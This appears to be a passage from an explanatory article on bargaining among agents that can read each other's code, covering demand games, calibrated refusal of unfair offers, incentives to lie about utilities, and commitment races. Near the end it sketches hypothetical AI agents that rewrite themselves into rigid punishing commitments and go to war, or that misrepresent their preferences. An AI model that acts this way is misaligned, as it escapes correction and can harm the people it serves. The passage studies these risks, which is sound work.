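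### The program that always demands $9

The contributor then narrowed the proposal to symmetric games, in which both players have the same moves and the same payoffs. A good program playing a copy of itself would choose the best outcome in which both players make the same move. Against a program with a fixed move, it would get the highest payoff it could.

Slepnev replied with the demand game. A program that meets both requirements, here called the adaptive program, demands $5 against a copy of itself. Against a program that always demands $9, it demands $1, because demanding more would leave it with nothing. The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column.

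| | Against the adaptive program | Against "always $9" |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive program | $5 | $1 |
| "Always $9" | $9 | $0 |

A player who expects to face the adaptive program does better by submitting "always $9" than by submitting the adaptive program. Two adaptive programs are therefore not in equilibrium, whereas two copies of CliqueBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma are. Slepnev considered this stability very desirable, because without it players have a reason to abandon a program as soon as they expect others to use it.

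A better design can't remove the conflict, as with the rock that had "$9" painted on it. A program that always demands $5 is a best reply to itself, but only because it gives up the $1 it could have had against a program that always demands $9.

The program "always $9" is also hard to dismiss as a rigged test. Oesterheld told Filan that most people would probably agree that a legitimate test of a decision theory must depend on what an agent does, not on which theory it follows, although he doubts that this condition is enough. "Always $9" meets the condition because it treats every opponent alike and the opponent's payoff depends only on what the opponent demands.

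### Whether the demand was aimed at the agent

The contributor thought stability mattered a great deal in a tournament, but was less sure that an agent should refuse $1 from a rock it happened to find. Like the commenters on the painted rock, the contributor thought refusing made sense if someone had put the rock there after predicting the agent's response, but not if the rock would have been there anyway. The contributor admitted that this argument had no formal version yet.

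To tell these cases apart, an agent needs to know where the opponent's program came from. A program that returns 9 has the same code whether a schemer wrote it or a monkey typed it. Programs in Tennenholtz's model receive only each other's code, so they can't respond differently to the two cases. The contributor instead had in mind an updateless agent that could examine the whole world as if it were one large program.

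An agent that can't tell whether an opponent's demand depends on its own policy has to choose one policy for all opponents. Suppose a share *n* of them are fixed programs that always demand $9. The rest were written by people who predicted the agent's policy, and they demand $9 if it would give in and $5 if it would not. An agent that gives in gets $1 from every opponent. An agent that always demands $5 gets nothing from the fixed programs and $5 from the others, for an average of 5(1 − *n*) dollars. Always demanding $5 therefore earns more on average if fewer than four fifths of opponents are fixed.

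If authors predict accurately, an agent that refuses demands for $9 never meets one aimed at it, because nobody gains by making one. If it does meet a demand for $9, it can infer that the demand is fixed and that refusing will cost it a dollar. But if it gives in for that reason, authors can predict this, and demanding $9 becomes profitable. An updateless agent therefore keeps refusing, much as it leaves the $1,000 behind when it can see that both of Newcomb's boxes are full.

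Evidence about a program's origin helps if it is hard to fake. Suppose the agent gives in only to demands that look fixed, and an author can disguise her program successfully with probability *d*. Demanding $9 in disguise earns her an average of 9*d* dollars, while an honest demand of half earns $5, so the disguise earns her more only if *d* is above 5/9.

One could try to define an aimed demand as one that the agent making it would not have made if the other agent's policy had been to refuse. This definition requires a theory of what would have happened if a fixed procedure had produced a different output, and LDT still has no generally accepted theory of this.

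The definition also gives uncertain results in ordinary cases. Suppose a man never predicts anyone, but demands nine tenths of every bargain because he inherited a stubborn temperament. Stubbornness may have spread among his ancestors because other people gave in to it. His demand would then depend on how people like his current opponent behaved in the past, but not on her own policy. She can discourage such demands only if her decision is linked to those of many others.

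### Why symmetric games are easier

When two copies of a program play the demand game without information about which player each represents, they must make the same demand, *x*. Each gets *x* if it is no more than $5 and nothing otherwise, so the best they can do is demand $5. An equal split is the only efficient outcome open to them, so they don't need a theory of fairness to reach it.

Even in a symmetric game, an equal outcome requires programs that ignore which player they are playing for. The demand game is symmetric, but Tennenholtz's construction supports a 9 to 1 split because the program can check whether it is playing for Player 1 or Player 2. The programs may also need a shared lottery, since two identical programs in the game of fighting and relinquishing get only 3⅛ each when they randomise separately.

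Now suppose Player 2 must pay a one-third tax on whatever he receives. If both demand $5, Player 1 keeps $5 and Player 2 keeps about $3.33. If Player 1 demands $4 and Player 2 demands $6, each keeps $4. The players can no longer both demand equal amounts and keep equal amounts. Two copies of a program that take the tax into account need a reason to choose one kind of equality over the other.

Slepnev noted that a small change to the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma causes trouble for a program that has to find the right outcome by maximising its payoff. In the symmetric game, such a program can compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection if it proves that the other player will make the same move. When the payoffs differ, the two players face different problems, and the program may be unable to prove this. FairBot avoids the difficulty only because its programmer chose mutual cooperation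 as the goal in advance.

Apart from symmetric games, the only class Slepnev considered solved was games in which players can transfer payoffs to each other one for one, as with money they value equally. The forum post *Freaky unfairness* describes his program for these games. The program calculates what each group of players could secure on its own and checks which of the other programs are copies of it. If they all are, it plays its part in an outcome based on the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what she adds to the group over all the orders in which players could join. For the used car, this means $1,500 each. Slepnev had to put the Shapley value into the program himself.

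The post disputes his claim that no group of players could gain by abandoning the program together. For example, if three people divide $9 by majority vote, the Shapley value gives them $3 each, but any two of them can agree to take $4.50 each and leave the third with nothing.

### Facts that the game leaves out

Slepnev suggested that some games may have no determinate solution because they omit facts that settle real bargains, such as the players' patience. The demand game does not specify how much either player would lose by waiting, but this loss matters a great deal in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model.

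In Rubinstein's model, the players take turns proposing a division, here of $10, until one of them accepts. Suppose that each round of delay reduces the value of a dollar to 90 cents for Player 1 and to 80 cents for Player 2. Let *x* be what Player 1 gets when she proposes, and let *y* be what Player 2 gets when he proposes. She offers him exactly what waiting a round would be worth to him, so 10 − *x* = 0.8*y*. He does the same for her, so 10 − *y* = 0.9*x*. These equations give *x* = 7.14. If she proposes first, they agree at once, and she gets $7.14 and he gets $2.86. If he were as patient as she is, she would get only $5.26.

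Patience therefore removes the indeterminacy, but only for players who can't commit to a strategy in advance. Rubinstein assumes that a player refuses an offer only when waiting would be better for her at that point. A threat to refuse forever has no effect, because the other player knows that the person making it would rather take something than nothing.

Programs can carry out that threat. Suppose both players submit a program that agrees at once to give $1 to Player 1 and $9 to the impatient Player 2 if it meets a copy of itself, and otherwise rejects every offer and demands all $10 in every round. Either player would get nothing by submitting a different program, so the players are in equilibrium. They could enforce any other split in the same way. The theorem for finite games does not strictly apply here, since players can propose any division and continue forever, but Kalai and colleagues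 say their result extends easily to games with infinitely many strategies.

A defender of Slepnev's suggestion could reply that the description still omits too much, such as whether one player published her program before the other wrote his, or whether both come from a town where people always split things evenly. Such facts may well determine which programs the players submit. But then those facts would help explain the division, which mutual prediction alone does not.

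A fact can also settle a bargain without making it fair. If the seller of the used car is behind on her rent, she can't wait as long as the buyer, so in Rubinstein's model she gets a lower price.

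## Refusing unfair offers with a calibrated probability

The buyer and seller of the used car failed to make a deal because each refused anything worse than their own fair point. If the seller had accepted any price that left her a profit, a buyer who foresaw this would have offered $5,001. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a policy between these extremes. An agent may accept less than it would get at its fair point, but only if the other side also gets less than it would at that point. An unfair demand then never earns more than a fair one, and people who sincerely disagree about fairness can still reach a deal.

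### Deals that leave both sides short

Yudkowsky's example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between Alice and Bob, who can read each other's source code and so can rely on any agreement they make. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they cooperate throughout, they get (12, 12), with Alice's payoff first. If they reach no agreement, they defect throughout and get (8, 8). Alice regards (12, 12) as fair.

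Suppose Bob will cooperate in only three of the rounds, and only if Alice cooperates in all four. She would get 9 and he would get 14. This outcome is better for her than 8, and it lies on the Pareto boundary. But if Bob can foresee that she would accept, he has no reason to offer (12, 12). Her policy would be exploitable, so Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse.

Now suppose Bob sincerely believes that he deserves 13. The most Alice can then get is 10.5, if they toss a coin to decide whether Bob defects in one round. (Yudkowsky's figures are 11 and 13, which the payoffs can't quite produce.) If Alice accepted (10.5, 13), she would give others a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favour themselves. She can safely accept (10, 11), though, because Bob then gets less than the 12 he would have had by agreeing with her. Bob can safely accept it too, because Alice gets less than the 10.5 he considers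 her due. Each may still think the other unreasonable, but neither has profited from the disagreement, and both get more than 8.

To find such a compromise, Yudkowsky suggests that each agent prepare a series of outcomes that starts at its fair point and gets steadily worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). If the terms become too lopsided, the agent stops and makes no deal.

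In the four-round game, suppose that for every point Alice falls short of 12, she requires Bob to fall at least half a point short of 12. For every point Bob falls short of 13, he requires Alice to fall at least a quarter of a point short of 10.5. The best outcome that meets both requirements is (10, 11). If Bob instead claimed 14 for himself and allowed Alice only 9, the best outcome at the same rates would be (8, 10), so he would lose a point by claiming more.

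Under the second part of Yudkowsky's rule, an agent should accept less than it would get without a deal only if the other side also gets less than it would without one. Alice therefore would not pay Bob to refrain from harming her.

### A probability for each offer

In the ultimatum game, every offer uses the whole $10, so the responder can't choose a deal that gives both players less. She can produce the same effect on average by refusing some of the time. If she regards $5 as her fair share, she accepts any offer of $5 or more, and she accepts a lower offer of *x* dollars with a probability slightly under

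5/(10 − *x*).

The proposer keeps 10 − *x* dollars whenever the responder accepts, so he averages slightly less than $5. The table lists each probability rounded down to a whole percent.

| Offer | Probability must be below | She accepts | Proposer averages | Responder averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | no limit | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 5/6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $3 | 5/7 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
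| $2 | 5/8 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 5/9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

The limits in the second column can't be any higher, because if the responder accepted $4 more than five times in six, a proposer would earn more on average by offering $4 than $5. She could also deter low offers by refusing everything below $5, but as Yudkowsky points out, two people would then get nothing if one considered $5 fair and the other $4.99. Under the calibrated policy, she accepts $4.99 more than 99 times in 100.

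The same policy preserves most of the value in the car sale. At the seller's fair price of $6,700, the buyer would gain $1,300. He offers $6,300, which would gain him $1,700. The seller accepts with a probability just under 13/17, or about 76 per cent, so on average he gains just under $1,300 and she gains just under $1,000. Together they lose nearly a quarter of the $3,000 on average, whereas they lost all of it with two fixed thresholds.

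When a refusal leaves the other side with something other than zero, the responder needs a more general formula. Let *F* be what the other side would get at her fair point, *G* what it would get if she accepted its demand, and *D* what it would get if she refused. She should accept with a probability slightly under

(*F* − *D*)/(*G* − *D*).

When Bob demands (10.5, 13), Alice calculates (12 − 8)/(13 − 8), or 80 per cent. If she accepts with a probability just below that, she averages about 10 and Bob averages just under 12. This is about as good for her as the compromise of (10, 11), and better for him. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post suggested accepting with a probability of exactly 80 per cent, but then Bob would do equally well whether or not he made the unfair demand. Alice therefore has to accept slightly less often to give him a reason not to make it.

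A proposer can use the policy too. Suppose a responder refuses everything below $9, and the proposer regards $5 each as fair. He offers her $9 with 55 per cent probability and otherwise makes a lower offer, which she refuses. She averages $4.95, less than the $5 she would get by accepting an even split, and he averages 55 cents. A proposer who always offered $9 would earn $1, but he would give every responder a reason to demand $9.

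Refusing unfair offers with a calibrated probability fixes the adaptive program from the demand game, which rewarded "always $9" by giving in to it. If the adaptive program demands $1 only 55 per cent of the time and $5 otherwise, "always $9" averages $4.95 against it, while a copy of the adaptive program still gets $5. If the program also gives in to every other fixed demand above $5 with a suitable probability, no player can gain by replacing a copy of it with a program that makes a fixed demand.

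The calibrated program also does better than strict refusal if some opponents would demand $9 whatever it did, because it averages about 55 cents against each of them instead of nothing. It earns more than giving in would as long as fewer than about 90% of opponents always demand $9, while the limit for strict refusal is 80%.

### Whether anyone would carry out the refusal

Calibrating the probability of refusal doesn't remove the old difficulty that, once an offer has been made, the responder does better by accepting it than by refusing. The policy works only for an updateless agent or for someone who can bind herself to the result of the random draw. The proposer also has to believe that the draw is honest.

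The online essay *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the idea at work. Before an annual review, its author told a manager that the probability of staying at the company would be 100 per cent after the highest rating, 90 per cent after an average one, 70 per cent after a below-average one and 50 per cent after a performance improvement plan. The author received an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager never saw the roll. The author had offered a way to verify it, but the company didn't think this necessary.

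One commenter warned that the announcement was well received because the author worked in financial risk management, and that colleagues elsewhere might have seen it as a nasty trick. Another doubted that it would influence anyone who didn't already respond to a fixed threshold. An optimistic proposer might even make a low offer and hope it is accepted. The calibrated policy can't raise offers above what a credible threshold of $5 would secure, but less is lost when a proposer makes a low offer anyway.

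The same commenter objected that a proposer could fix an offer of $2 before hearing the responder's probabilities, then leave her to accept or reject it at random. If she accepts $2 with a probability of 62 per cent no matter when he fixed his offer, he averages $4.96 and gains nothing by moving early. But he could still gain if moving early influenced which policy she adopted, so this doesn't show that agents would stop racing to commit first.

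### Yielding to a threat

The formula applies to threats as well as offers. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and get −100 each. Suppose both drivers think it would be fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2.

One driver now announces that he will never swerve. He gets 5 if the other driver yields and −100 if they crash, so his threat works if she always yields. The fair coin toss would give him 2. To make the threat worth less to him than that, she should yield with a probability just under 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. If she yields 97 per cent of the time, he averages 1.85.

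Her own average is −3.97, compared with −1 for always yielding, so the policy leaves her worse off against someone who would have driven straight at her anyway. She benefits with other drivers, who foresee her policy and only want the best result for themselves, because they agree to toss the coin, and she then averages 2 instead of −1. With these payoffs, the policy is better than always yielding if no more than about half the drivers she meets would go straight whatever she did.

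Suppose instead that the other driver would lose only 10 in a crash, while she would still lose 100. She must now yield less than 80 per cent of the time to keep his average below 2. If she crashes with him one time in five, she averages −20.8, so the policy beats always yielding only if fewer than about one driver in eight is immovable. The policy works best for people who have little to lose from a refusal and are dealing with someone who has a lot to lose.

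### Armstrong's variant

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler scheme in which each side receives what the other thinks is fair for it. Bob thinks Alice should get 10.5 and Alice thinks Bob should get 12, so the result is (10.5, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). They could produce it with a lottery that picks the outcome Alice thinks is fair 25 per cent of the time, the outcome Bob thinks is fair 60 per cent of the time, and no deal 15 per cent of the time.

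The next table compares this with the earlier policy, in which each player required the other to lose something. Alice's fair point is (12, 12) throughout.

| Fair point that Bob states | Outcome with penalties | Outcome under Armstrong's variant |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 12) | (12, 12) | (12, 12) |
| (10.5, 13) | (10, 11) | (10.5, 12) |
| (9, 14) | (8, 10) | (9, 12) |

Under Armstrong's variant, Bob gets 12 whatever he states, so he neither gains nor loses by exaggerating, but every exaggeration lowers Alice's payoff. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents who put their own payoffs first and break ties by choosing the outcome that is worse for the other player. A pirate in Bob's position would state (9, 14), or something still more extreme, and so would anyone who slightly enjoyed seeing Alice lose. Bob could also threaten to state a fair point that was worse for Alice unless she did him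 a favour, since he would lose nothing by carrying out the threat.

Armstrong replied that players can make such threats under any system. Even if a coin toss decided who would dictate the outcome, each player could promise to be a kinder dictator if the other promised the same. That is true, but a penalty at least makes Bob lose something by threatening. In the table, he loses a point by moving from (10.5, 13) to (9, 14).

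Some commenters thought that the penalties were themselves a kind of blackmail, and that rational agents would shrink them. If Alice reduces her penalty, Bob gets more, and so does she, because Bob has tied her payoff to his own. Each so has a reason to reduce their penalty, and as both penalties approach zero, the outcome approaches Armstrong's. A tiny penalty is enough to deter a pirate who compares his payoffs exactly, but a larger one is needed if he makes mistakes or expects to meet people who are easier to exploit.

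### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a series of posts by Scott Garrabrant with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, formalizes Yudkowsky's rule for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The name is slightly misleading, since a player may be content to exploit others. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's fair set.

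If players could choose any fair sets they liked, their sets might have no outcome in common, so Garrabrant restricts the sets. For every combination of strategies, a player must have at least one acceptable response, meaning one that would leave her unexploited, and any random mixture of two acceptable responses must also be acceptable. The acceptable responses also can't change abruptly. If a sequence of combinations and acceptable responses to them approaches a limit, the limiting response must be an acceptable response to the limiting combination. An outcome then belongs to her fair set if her part in it is one of her acceptable responses to it.

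Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists also use to show that Nash equilibria exist, guarantees an outcome in which every player's strategy is acceptable to that player. The shared set therefore isn't empty. It is also closed and bounded, so the sum of the players' utilities reaches a maximum within it, and an outcome with that maximum is Pareto optimal within the set.

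Garrabrant illustrates the procedure with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the first player cooperates with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. The first gets 2*q* − *p* and the second gets 2*p* − *q*, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Suppose each player feels exploited if the other gets more. The first player's fair set then requires that *p* be no greater than *q*, and the second's that *q* be no greater than *p*. Together they require equal probabilities, and the best such outcome is full cooperation, which gives each player 1.

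Suppose each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always does. Each claims a payoff of 1.1 and allows the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, that player requires the other to fall short of 0.8 by at least a tenth as much. The best outcome that satisfies both is for each to cooperate about 77 per cent of the time and get about 0.77. By each demanding a small advantage, the players lose nearly a quarter of what they could have had, though they still do much better than the zero they would get from mutual defection.

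The definition doesn't always determine a single result. If the second player always cooperates and considers this fair, the first player can cooperate with any probability and the outcome will be in both fair sets. Each of these outcomes is Pareto optimal, because whatever the first player gives up benefits the second. The procedure picks one arbitrarily, so it neither protects the unconditional cooperator nor recommends exploiting him.

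### More than two parties

In a later post in *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant adds a bystander to the Prisoner's Dilemma who has no moves, but whose utility rises by as much as the other two players' combined utility falls. Since the bystander can't respond to anything, his fair set has to contain every outcome. The three utilities always sum to zero, so no change can help one person without hurting another, and every outcome is Pareto optimal. Mutual defection therefore qualifies along with full cooperation. Garrabrant generalises the definition to handle players who have preferences but no control.

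A third party might also help avoid waste. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10 and each thinks a fair split gives them $6 and the other $4. Under Armstrong's variant, each gets $4 and they waste $2. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested giving the $2 to a third person, Charlie, and using the same arrangement whenever Charlie disagreed with one of them. The money would then not be wasted, and nobody could gain by exaggerating.

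But Charlie now profits when Alice and Bob disagree, so he has a reason to bribe one of them to keep disagreeing. The commenter proposed paying Charlie less if hiding a bribe was possible but difficult, and adding more people if bribery was easy. The scheme still fails when everyone has to take part in the same deal, because no outsider is left to receive the remainder.

With three parties, even the original rule becomes ambiguous. If Alice gets less than her fair share and Charlie gains, it is unclear whether it matters that Bob also loses. A policy that required every other party to lose would protect her from both, but it would also let one person's disagreement make everyone worse off. If she required only the person who made the unfair demand to lose, Bob could make the demand on Charlie's behalf and they could split the profit later.

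### Unknown and misreported payoffs

The acceptance formula uses the other side's payoffs, which an agent may not know. In Chicken, suppose a driver believes that a crash would give her opponent a payoff of −100, when his payoff would really be −10. She yields 97 per cent of the time, so he averages 4.55 and gains by threatening her. If she can't rule out the −10 figure, she has to yield less than 80 per cent of the time, and many of the resulting crashes would be unnecessary if his payoff were in fact −100. If she knows nothing about his payoffs, she can't be certain that any positive probability of yielding will deter him.

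This gives people a reason to misrepresent what they want. A driver who plans to threaten others should exaggerate his fear of a crash so that they think a small risk will deter him.

Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves that some incentive to lie is unavoidable for a large class of bargaining methods. The proof covers any procedure that takes the utilities two people report and always picks an outcome, or a lottery between outcomes, that is Pareto optimal according to those reports. The only other main assumption is that if the reported problem is the same for both people, both get the same utility. Armstrong then describes two situations in which a lie by one person produces exactly the same reports.

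| Reported utilities (*x*, *y*) | True utilities in the first situation | True utilities in the second situation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.95, 0.4) | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |

In the first situation, honest reports lead to (0.95, 0.95). Player *y* could instead claim that this option is worth only 0.4 to him, which produces the reports in the left-hand column. If the procedure responds with any lottery between (0, 1) and the disputed option, his true average is above 0.95, so he gains by lying. To prevent this, the procedure must pick the disputed option, (1, 0), or a lottery between those two.

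In the second situation, honest reports lead to (0.55, 0.55). Player *x* can produce the same left-hand column by overstating the value of two options. Since the procedure depends only on the reports, it must again pick the disputed option, (1, 0), or a lottery between them. The disputed option is really worth 0.6 to her and (1, 0) is worth 1, so by lying she gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. Whatever the procedure does with these reports, a player can gain by lying in one of the two situations.

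Giving up Pareto optimality makes honest methods possible. In Armstrong's example, two people toss a coin and the winner decides, so she has no reason to hide what she wants. But in the first situation, the winner would take 1 and leave the other person with 0, so each would average 0.5 instead of 0.95. Yudkowsky says he devised the probabilistic policy in response to this proof. He wanted to stay as close as possible to the Pareto boundary while removing the incentive to misstate one's idea of fairness, which he saw as the counterpart of lying about one's utilities.

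His policy doesn't remove the incentive to lie about utilities. Suppose the buyer values the car at $8,000 but persuades the seller that he values it at only $7,000, and both believe in splitting the gain equally. She now considers $6,000 fair instead of $6,500, so if he offers $6,000, she accepts with certainty and never applies the calibrated probabilities for unfair offers.

An honest bargainer can lose a lot to a liar. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, concluded that under two standard methods, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can secure any definite outcome that both sides prefer to the disagreement point. Roughly, she reports such low utilities for the alternatives that they no longer seem to benefit her, though she may also have to adjust a few other values. The honest party gets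 barely more than she would have had without a deal, yet believes the bargain was fair. If both sides lie this way, they usually reach no deal.

*Lying in negotiations*, another of Armstrong's posts, extends the result to every bargaining solution that depends only on the players' utilities and the disagreement point. A liar can claim to be any possible partner and so get whatever outcome that partner could have obtained from an honest player. Giving up Pareto optimality isn't enough to prevent this. The only methods Armstrong found that reward honesty are variants of choosing a dictator at random, and they give up most of the gains from trade.

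He suggests that an agent could find out the other side's real preferences by inspecting its code or its past conduct, and refuse to trade with anyone who conceals them. The agent could also hide its own preferences, or bargain with many people at once, so that a liar would have trouble inventing one set of preferences that exploited them all. The first remedy suits Yudkowsky's setting, where agents can read each other's source code. But reading the code may not be enough if someone wrote the agent, or the agent rewrote itself, to sincerely want whatever gave it a strong bargaining position.

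### Other trading partners

A random refusal deters an unfair offer only if the proposer loses something when refused. Yudkowsky warns that an agent must take the other side's alternatives into account. In his example, the fair deal is 100 paperclips at 10 cents each, and each is worth 16 cents to the buyer, so he gains $6. A seller might agree to sell him only 50 at the unfair price of 6 cents, so that he gains $5. That is less than he would gain from the fair deal, as the rule requires, but only if he can't buy more elsewhere. If he can buy another 50 next door on the same terms, he gains $10 in all.

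The same problem affects the ultimatum game if the proposer can try again. Suppose he offers the first responder $4 and, if she refuses, can offer a second responder an even split of the $10. If the first responder accepts with a probability of 83 per cent, he averages about $5.83, more than the $5 he would earn by making her a fair offer. Her refusal now leaves him with $5 instead of nothing, so *D* equals *F* and the formula sets her probability of accepting $4 to zero, even though her refusal costs him at most a dollar.

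Tolerant responders create a similar weakness. Yudkowsky considers a population in which most people accept a $3 offer 70 per cent of the time, so a proposer who offers them $3 averages $4.90. The rest are pushovers who accept it 90 per cent of the time, so the proposer averages $6.30 with them. A proposer who can't tell the two groups apart earns more on average by offering $3 than $5 if more than one person in 14 is a pushover.

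The others can restore the deterrent by refusing more often. If a fifth of the population are pushovers, the rest must accept a $3 offer less than about 67 per cent of the time, and if half are pushovers, less than about 53 per cent. Once pushovers make up more than about 79 per cent of the population, proposers do better by offering $3 even if everyone else always refuses it. As before, each person would prefer to leave the refusing to others.

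### Any fair point will do

Yudkowsky's rule assumes that the agent already knows what is fair. He calls this part of the proposal "magical" and acknowledges that utilities have no common unit. He hoped that knowing how an agent should use a fair point might eventually help show what that point should be. The rule works equally well with other choices of fair point.

Suppose everyone believes that the responder deserves $7. A responder who follows the rule accepts $7 or more, and accepts a lower offer of *x* dollars with a probability slightly under 3/(10 − *x*). A proposer who offers $7 keeps $3, and any lower offer earns him slightly less on average, so proposers offer $7 and responders accept. This custom is as stable as an even split, and so is one that gives the responder $2.

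A responder can't exploit this freedom by announcing stricter probabilities. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why she shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share she receives, which would reward very generous offers. The proposer would then do best by offering her about $6.67. She would accept only four times in nine and average about $2.96, less than she gets from an even split. She could instead treat $9 as her fair share and apply the usual formula, which would earn her $9 from a proposer who always gave in. But a proposer who considered $5 fair and followed the rule would hold her average just below $5.

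The rule therefore rewards a player for having the same idea of fairness as the people she deals with. She loses some of her deals if she claims more than they think she is due, and people will offer her less if she settles for less. Yudkowsky concludes that everyone has an incentive to adopt the same "Galactic Schelling Point", a division that stands out so clearly that even agents who had never met would expect each other to choose it. He doesn't say what makes a division stand out, or why the one that does should be fair.

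People could try to reach a common standard by adjusting their fair points whenever others refuse their offers, but a group that stubbornly refused would then pull everyone else's standard toward its own. If they don't adjust, they keep losing money to refused offers. If a proposer moved to a town where responders consider $7 fair and kept offering half, they would refuse his offers more than four times in ten.

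## Races to commit first, and renegotiation as a remedy

A policy of calibrated refusal deters an unfair demand only if the person making it knows about the policy before committing to the demand. It can't deter someone who has already committed to demanding $6 out of $10. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents therefore have a reason to commit as early as they can, and may do so before they know enough to avoid a disaster.

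### How a race starts

Kokotajlo's argument concerns what he calls consequentialists, in the narrow sense of agents that choose solely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care how its present options came about, so it treats a demand meant to exploit it like any other fact. A race between two of these agents develops in four steps.

1. Each agent gives in to any demand it believes to be fixed, as long as giving in pays better than a fight.
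2. Anyone who foresees this gains by fixing a demand and letting the agent find out about it.
3. An agent can protect itself by fixing its own demand before it finds out. Both sides therefore want to commit before they learn what the other has done.
4. If both manage this, neither commitment takes account of the other, and incompatible demands lead to a conflict that neither side wanted.

In Chicken, the first driver to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash.

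The demand game shows how strong the temptation to commit can be. Suppose each player can either commit to a demand of $6 or wait. A player who waits asks for $4 if she sees that the other has committed, and if both wait, they take $5 each. Let *q* be the probability that the other player commits. Committing earns 6(1 − *q*) dollars on average and waiting earns 4*q* + 5(1 − *q*), so committing is better when *q* is below one fifth. If the players can commit to $9 instead, which leaves $1 for a player who waits, committing is better when *q* is below four fifths.

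In the only equilibrium where both players behave alike, each commits with that probability. With $6 demands, they clash 4 per cent of the time and average $4.80 each. With $9 demands, they clash 64 per cent of the time and average $1.80 each.

An agent commits "first" in the relevant sense if it commits before it learns about the other's commitment; the order in time matters little. A seller who fixes her price on Tuesday without opening the letter that the buyer sent on Monday is in as strong a position as he is.

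The pressure to commit early also makes the commitments worse. Agents would do better collectively if they learned about the world and each other before committing, but each one gains by committing while it still knows little. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and they go to war.

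A delay in communication can have the same effect. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

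One objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, so other agents might not either. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to commit. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't bind herself to do it. An artificial agent might only have to alter its code to commit. It might also care less about its reputation. And people do fight costly wars when no authority restrains them. Even so, Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

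### Whether updateless agents would race

An updateless agent doesn't give in to a demand merely because it has already been made, so an opponent seems to gain nothing by committing early. This is Yudkowsky's answer to the problem, and he thinks a sound agent ignores who committed first. Under his rule of calibrated refusal, an unfair demand gets the opponent slightly less than a fair one would, no matter when it was made, so committing sooner doesn't help.

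Kokotajlo can accept this as advice, because an agent who reasons this way isn't a consequentialist in his sense. But the agent has to adopt the policy at some point, and he compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. No real agent can work out everything that follows from its beliefs, so it must decide how long to think before it binds itself, and it faces the same pressure to hurry. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to make the resolution binding. DiGiovanni likewise treats a decision to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment.

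Mikhail Samin has defended a policy like Yudkowsky's. He sees no danger in letting others commit first, because it is irrational to commit to a threat against someone with this policy. DiGiovanni replies that such a commitment is irrational only for someone who knows about the policy. Someone who committed earlier may have expected a different policy.

Even a small doubt about the other agent's policy can make bargaining fail. Suppose Alice accepts a $6 demand 83 per cent of the time, so that demanding $6 would give Bob $4.98 on average, slightly less than the $5 he would get by demanding $5. Bob has to fix his demand before he learns her policy. If he thinks there is more than about a 2 per cent chance that Alice always gives in, he expects more from demanding $6. His reasoning is sound, but they lose the deal 17 per cent of the time. Alice could deter him by refusing more often, but how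 much more often depends on what she thinks he believes, and she has to decide that before she meets him.

Martín Soto makes a related point about updatelessness in general. An updateless agent judges policies by its prior, the beliefs it started with, and two such agents may have priors that lead to a clash. Suppose each of two players starts out 90 per cent confident that the other will settle for $4. Holding out for $6 then has an expected value of $5.40, which beats the $5 from an even split. If both adopt this policy and are fully updateless, they keep to it even after reading each other's code and seeing that neither will settle.

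Either player could instead plan to hold out only against opponents who will give way. But anyone who foresees this plan has a reason to become an opponent who won't give way. A player who ignores whether her opponent will give way can't be exploited this way, but she also can't avoid a clash with someone who was never trying to exploit her. An agent therefore has to choose which facts about its opponent to ignore, and this choice also depends on its prior.

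Yudkowsky's rule removes the reward for racing against someone who is known to follow it. Races would end altogether only if agents also expected each other to follow the rule before having any evidence that the others did.

### An argument that races are easy to avoid

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (a 2025 forum post; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't need to hurry, because an agent gives up its advantage only when it looks at the other's commitment, for instance by simulating the other agent. If neither looks, both can think for as long as they like. Both then choose moderate demands, because each knows that the other is also choosing without looking.

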